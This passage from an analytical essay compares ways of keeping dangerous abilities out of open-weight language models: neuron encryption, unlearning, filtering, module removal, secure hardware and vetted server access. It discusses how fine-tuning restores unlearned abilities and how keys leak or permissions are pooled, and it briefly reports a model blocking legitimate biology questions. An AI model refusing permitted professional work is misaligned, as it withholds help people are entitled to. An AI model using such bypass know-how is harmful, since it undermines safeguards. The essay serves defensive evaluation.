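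- **Encrypted and pruned:** the same ordinary model without the neurons that SecNeuron would lock.
- **Filtered:** a model pretrained on data from which a realistic, imperfect filter has removed the subject.
- **Module removed:** a model pretrained with gradient routing, without the module for the subject.
- **Control:** a model that never saw the subject at all.

The control has to be cleaner than the filtered model, because real filters let some documents through. The easiest way to guarantee this is to use a subject that the experimenters add to the training data themselves, such as a rare programming language and a set of invented facts. The facts would show whether stored knowledge survives, and the language would show whether a skill does. A second version of the control should have the same number of neurons pruned, so that a difference in size can't explain the result.

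*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) already uses a control of this kind for unlearning. Each model first unlearned a tenth of a dataset, and the attacker then fine-tuned it on a tenth of the removed material. The control, a model that never saw the removed material, stayed poor at reproducing it throughout the attack. One version of NPO stayed close to the control, while the other methods moved further from it. The attack was small, but the control makes the results much easier to interpret than Lo and colleagues'.

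Every model should then receive the same training texts, the same token budgets and the same number of attempts to find good settings. Budgets could run from 100,000 tokens to 300 million. Let *N*(*s*) be the number of tokens a model needs to reach score *s* on the subject. The useful figure is

head start = *N*_control(*s*) / *N*_protected(*s*)

The head start is the number of training tokens the control needs to reach a certain score, divided by the number the encrypted model needs. If the control needs 300 million tokens and the encrypted model needs 30 million, the head start is 10, and the published file has saved the attacker nine tenths of the training. A head start of 1 means nothing useful was left in the file. Encryption should give a head start close to 1, well below that of unlearning, if the pruned weights held the ability, but one about as large as unlearning's if the surviving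 neurons kept most of the structure.

The experimenters should count only gains above the control's starting score. Pruning can also remove some general ability, leaving a model with a lower score than if it had never learned the subject. The first gains from further training then only repair that damage. Similar damage may have lowered SecNeuron's locked scores.

Two variations would help to explain the result. One is to fine-tune on unrelated text, as *Erase or Hide?* also considers, because such text can uncover the locked facts but not teach them. The other is to vary which keys the user has. Someone with keys for every task but one has many more of the neurons that the locked task shares with others than someone with a single key, and would probably recover the locked task faster.

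The test would take fairly little compute at a modest scale. It requires four pretraining runs: the ordinary model, the filtered one, the one with modules and the control. With one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, each run would take about three and a half days on a single accelerator at the speed assumed above. The results might not hold for the largest models, but they would be the first measurement of SecNeuron's resistance to retraining.

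## Leaked keys, authorised users and permanent removal

A vaccine laboratory might need a model's knowledge of a pathogen, even though the developer wants to keep that knowledge from the public. If the developer encrypted the relevant neurons, it can send the laboratory a key, and the laboratory can use the knowledge without sending unpublished data to anyone else's server. But everyone who downloaded the model has the same encrypted neurons, so one leaked key would unlock the knowledge for all of them.

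### What a key makes possible

Encryption allows permissions to change without a new download and lets one file replace many versions. Five tasks allow 31 combinations of one or more permissions. For OPT-6.7B, a separate 6.4-gigabyte version for each combination would take up almost 200 gigabytes in total, and the developer would have to maintain them all. Wang and colleagues argue that unlearning can't serve such changing needs because it is irreversible.

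That is true of the published copy, but the developer still has the original model and could send the laboratory only the missing part, such as a withheld GRAM module or the neurons that SecNeuron would have encrypted. In OPT-6.7B, the neurons for one task take up about half a gigabyte. The laboratory would get the same ability, and the public would have no copy of it, even in encrypted form.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* objects that withholding weights undermines the purpose of an open release, and that delivering them securely becomes impractical with larger models or more levels of access. For a model with 200 billion parameters, it estimates that an adapter would be 3.7 gibibytes and a key only 539 kibibytes. But 3.7 gibibytes is a small download for anyone who can run a model of that size. The objection is stronger for a company that sells features to thousands of customers.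 A developer should approve far fewer people to use a dangerous ability, so sending each of them a larger file is practical.

### Stolen keys

A closed model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte if each weight needs one byte. A thief must copy all of it out of the developer's network, and the developer can limit large transfers and watch for them. Releasing an encrypted model gives up this protection because the thief already has the large file and needs only the keys. The 32 AES keys that unlock everything in a five-task SecNeuron model take up 512 bytes at 128 bits each, so a thief could post them in a single message.

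A leak of the developer's master key would do the most damage, because anyone who has it can produce a personal key for any set of attributes. A stolen personal key opens everything its owner could open, and SecNeuron's protection against collusion doesn't prevent this.

The risk grows with the number of people who hold a key. If each holder independently has a probability *p* of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* holders in *t* years is

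1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

Suppose *p*, the yearly chance that any one holder's key leaks, is 0.1%. With ten holders, the chance of a leak within five years is about 5%, but with 1,000 holders it is 63% in the first year. A lock might therefore be good enough for a capability that only a handful of laboratories need, but not for programming, where a large share of a model's users would need the key.

### Published weights and pooled permissions

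An authorised user can also publish the decrypted neurons, which anyone could then insert into the public file. Decryption gives every user identical weights, so a leaked copy doesn't identify who leaked it. A leaked AES key doesn't identify the leaker either, because everyone with the same permission uses the same keys. A developer could mark each user's weights with small differences, but would then have to prepare a separate file for each user.

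Users can pool their permissions in the same way. Suppose a hospital has permission for Health and a software company has permission for Code. Each can decrypt its own neurons and send the other a copy, so that both have both abilities. A group of users whose permissions together cover every task can reassemble the original model. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases from their main threat model and leave them to the access policy or to secure hardware.

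An access policy doesn't help much here, because it controls who gets a key but not what people do with the neurons they decrypt. All the developer can do is avoid granting permissions that would be dangerous in combination, even to different users. The developer should assume that one group could end up with every ability that has ever been unlocked for anyone.

### Why revocation comes too late

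If a developer withdraws someone's permission, it can refuse to issue them new keys and can encrypt the next release differently, but their old keys will still open the old file. An expiry date doesn't solve this, because a personal key issued in 2026 will always satisfy a file's requirement for the attribute "Year = 2026". Even if the developer could disable the key, the user might already have saved the decrypted weights.

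A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it completely. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after releasing them. It was complying with a US government order against their use by foreign nationals, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Many cybersecurity experts criticised the government's actions, and Fable was still unavailable two weeks later. A laboratory with decrypted weights could have kept working. Revocation thus protects the public from misuse but leaves legitimate users dependent on decisions by the developer and its government.

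### Keeping the weights in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is secure hardware that hides a model's weights from the machine's owner. The hardware sends the developer a signed report on the software running inside it, a step called remote attestation. If the developer approves that software, it releases the keys to the TEE, which decrypts the neurons and runs the model. The user receives only the model's answers.

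Wang and colleagues suggest keeping all the keys in the TEE as well. This would make it much harder for users to leak keys, publish weights or pool their permissions. The developer could also require the software to request approval every week and delete the decrypted weights if it isn't approved. A TEE doesn't stop a user with permission for Code from asking for malware, but the approved software could include a filter that the user can't switch off.

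This approach needs special hardware, since common secure chips can't run a full language model. Some data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode, but most hospitals and families don't own one. The developer also has to trust the chip maker. An attacker who owns the machine can tamper with it for as long as they like, and if they extract the weights from one machine, they could release them to everyone.

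Putting only the locked neurons in the TEE would need less protected memory, but the owner could then record those neurons' inputs and outputs and use them to train replacements. Even if the whole model runs inside the TEE, a user can collect its answers and train another model on them.

With a TEE, users could still run the locked ability on their own machines and keep their data private. But they couldn't inspect its neurons, fine-tune them without approved software or share them with colleagues, so the model would in effect be closed for that ability.

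### How long the encryption has to last

The developer can't recall a published ciphertext, so the encryption has to hold for as long as the locked ability is dangerous. The weakest part of SecNeuron in this respect is the attribute-based encryption that protects the AES keys. It relies on bilinear pairings, operations that combine two points on an elliptic curve. In a typical scheme of this kind, the developer hides a value *M*, from which the software derives an AES key, by publishing

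*C* = *M* · *Y*ˢ

*Y* is part of the public key and *s* is a secret random number. The ciphertext also contains *h*ˢ, where *h* is another public value. Anyone who could work out *s* from *h* and *h*ˢ could calculate *Y*ˢ, divide *C* by it and recover *M* without a personal key.

Finding *s* is called the discrete logarithm problem. No publicly known method solves it on ordinary computers at the sizes that well-designed schemes use, but Shor's algorithm, from 1994, would solve it quickly on a large quantum computer. An attacker with such a computer could recover the AES keys and decrypt the whole model. AES is less vulnerable. The best general quantum attack would reduce a search of 2¹²⁸ keys to about 2⁶⁴ steps, and 256-bit keys would restore a wide security margin.

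Quantum computers that can break codes don't exist yet, but officials take them very seriously because someone could collect encrypted data now and decrypt it a decade later, as Martin (2026) explains in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Attackers don't have to intercept an encrypted open-weight model, because the developer publishes it.

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, in *Feds*). The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

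The *New York Times* has since reported that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). Pairings use special elliptic curves, and it is unclear from the public reports whether the weakness extends to them. Until this is known, developers have good reason not to publish a dangerous ability encrypted with a pairing-based scheme.

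SecNeuron could avoid this problem with a small change. The developer could leave the encrypted AES keys out of the public file and send each approved user the right keys directly, encrypted with one of the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Someone with only the public file would then have to break AES. The developer would lose the automatic matching of keys to attributes, but the developer has to check each user anyway. Tiered Language Models don't use pairings, but they have no security proof either, so it is hard to say how long their lock would last.

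How long the protection must last depends on the ability. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a hacking skill that is exceptional today may be common long before anyone builds a large quantum computer. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous could remain harmful for decades.

### Vetted access to the full model

Removal leaves no key to leak and no ciphertext to break, and the developer can still serve the full model to approved users. The large American AI companies already have programmes for vetting such users, although the public versions of the models in those programmes are closed too.

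Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals:

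| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

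The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* show how much control a developer keeps by running the model itself. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, and it generally stores users' data to look for misuse. Until 15 December 2026, customers with Defense Access can use API keys, the codes that let their software connect to the model, only if the keys expire within seven days. After that date, the programme does not allow them at this level. A stolen key therefore gives the thief at most a week of access to a monitored service, without access to the model's weights.

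OpenAI has similar arrangements for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists vaccine development among the approved uses. Customers must report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces that OpenAI is giving the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research. The coalition works on vaccines against epidemic threats, including Ebola. So some vaccine researchers can already use abilities that the public doesn't get, without anyone publishing those abilities in encrypted form.

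Vetting can burden honest users. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. In summer 2026, while Anthropic was still setting up its access programme for the life sciences, Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand is causing delays. Mythos customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, though some are exempt. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

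A developer of open models couldn't copy Anthropic's arrangement exactly. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who had Fable's weights could run it without the safeguards. The developer would first have to make a reduced model through filtering, unlearning or deleting a module. The developer would also have to protect the full weights on its servers, since a thief could still publish them, although the thief would have to steal a very large file instead of a short key.

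Giving authorised users access to dangerous abilities is a weak reason to publish those abilities in encrypted form. The developer can meet most of the same needs by running the full model on a server, where it can also withdraw access. The strongest remaining case for encryption is a laboratory that can't send its data to an outside server, but even then the developer could privately deliver the weights left out of the public release, preferably into a trusted execution environment (TEE).

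The table compares how each approach holds up against the three adversaries. The first column also reflects the evidence on relearning.

| Approach | Downloader without keys | Partly authorised user | Authorised user who leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Can often restore the ability with very little training | No such user | No key to leak |
| Filtering or deleting a module | Has to teach the model the subject, which can still be cheap if good texts are available | No such user | No key to leak, unless the developer shares the module |
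| Encrypted neurons (SecNeuron) | Can't realistically break AES, but might train replacements or attack the published key ciphertext | Starts with most of the model and can pool decrypted neurons with others | Can release the ability permanently with a few hundred bytes |
| Secret arrangement of weights (Tiered Language Models) | Failed to extract stored facts in one type of fine-tuning attack, but could teach the model similar skills | Has the keys to lower levels, with little evidence on whether they help | Can release the ability permanently by publishing the key |
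| Encrypted neurons in a TEE | Same as for encrypted neurons | Can't copy or pool neurons unless the hardware fails | Can share answers, but not weights unless the hardware fails |
| Reduced model published, full model on a server | Same as for the removal method used | Has to get past the server's controls | Can share answers or an account until the developer closes it |
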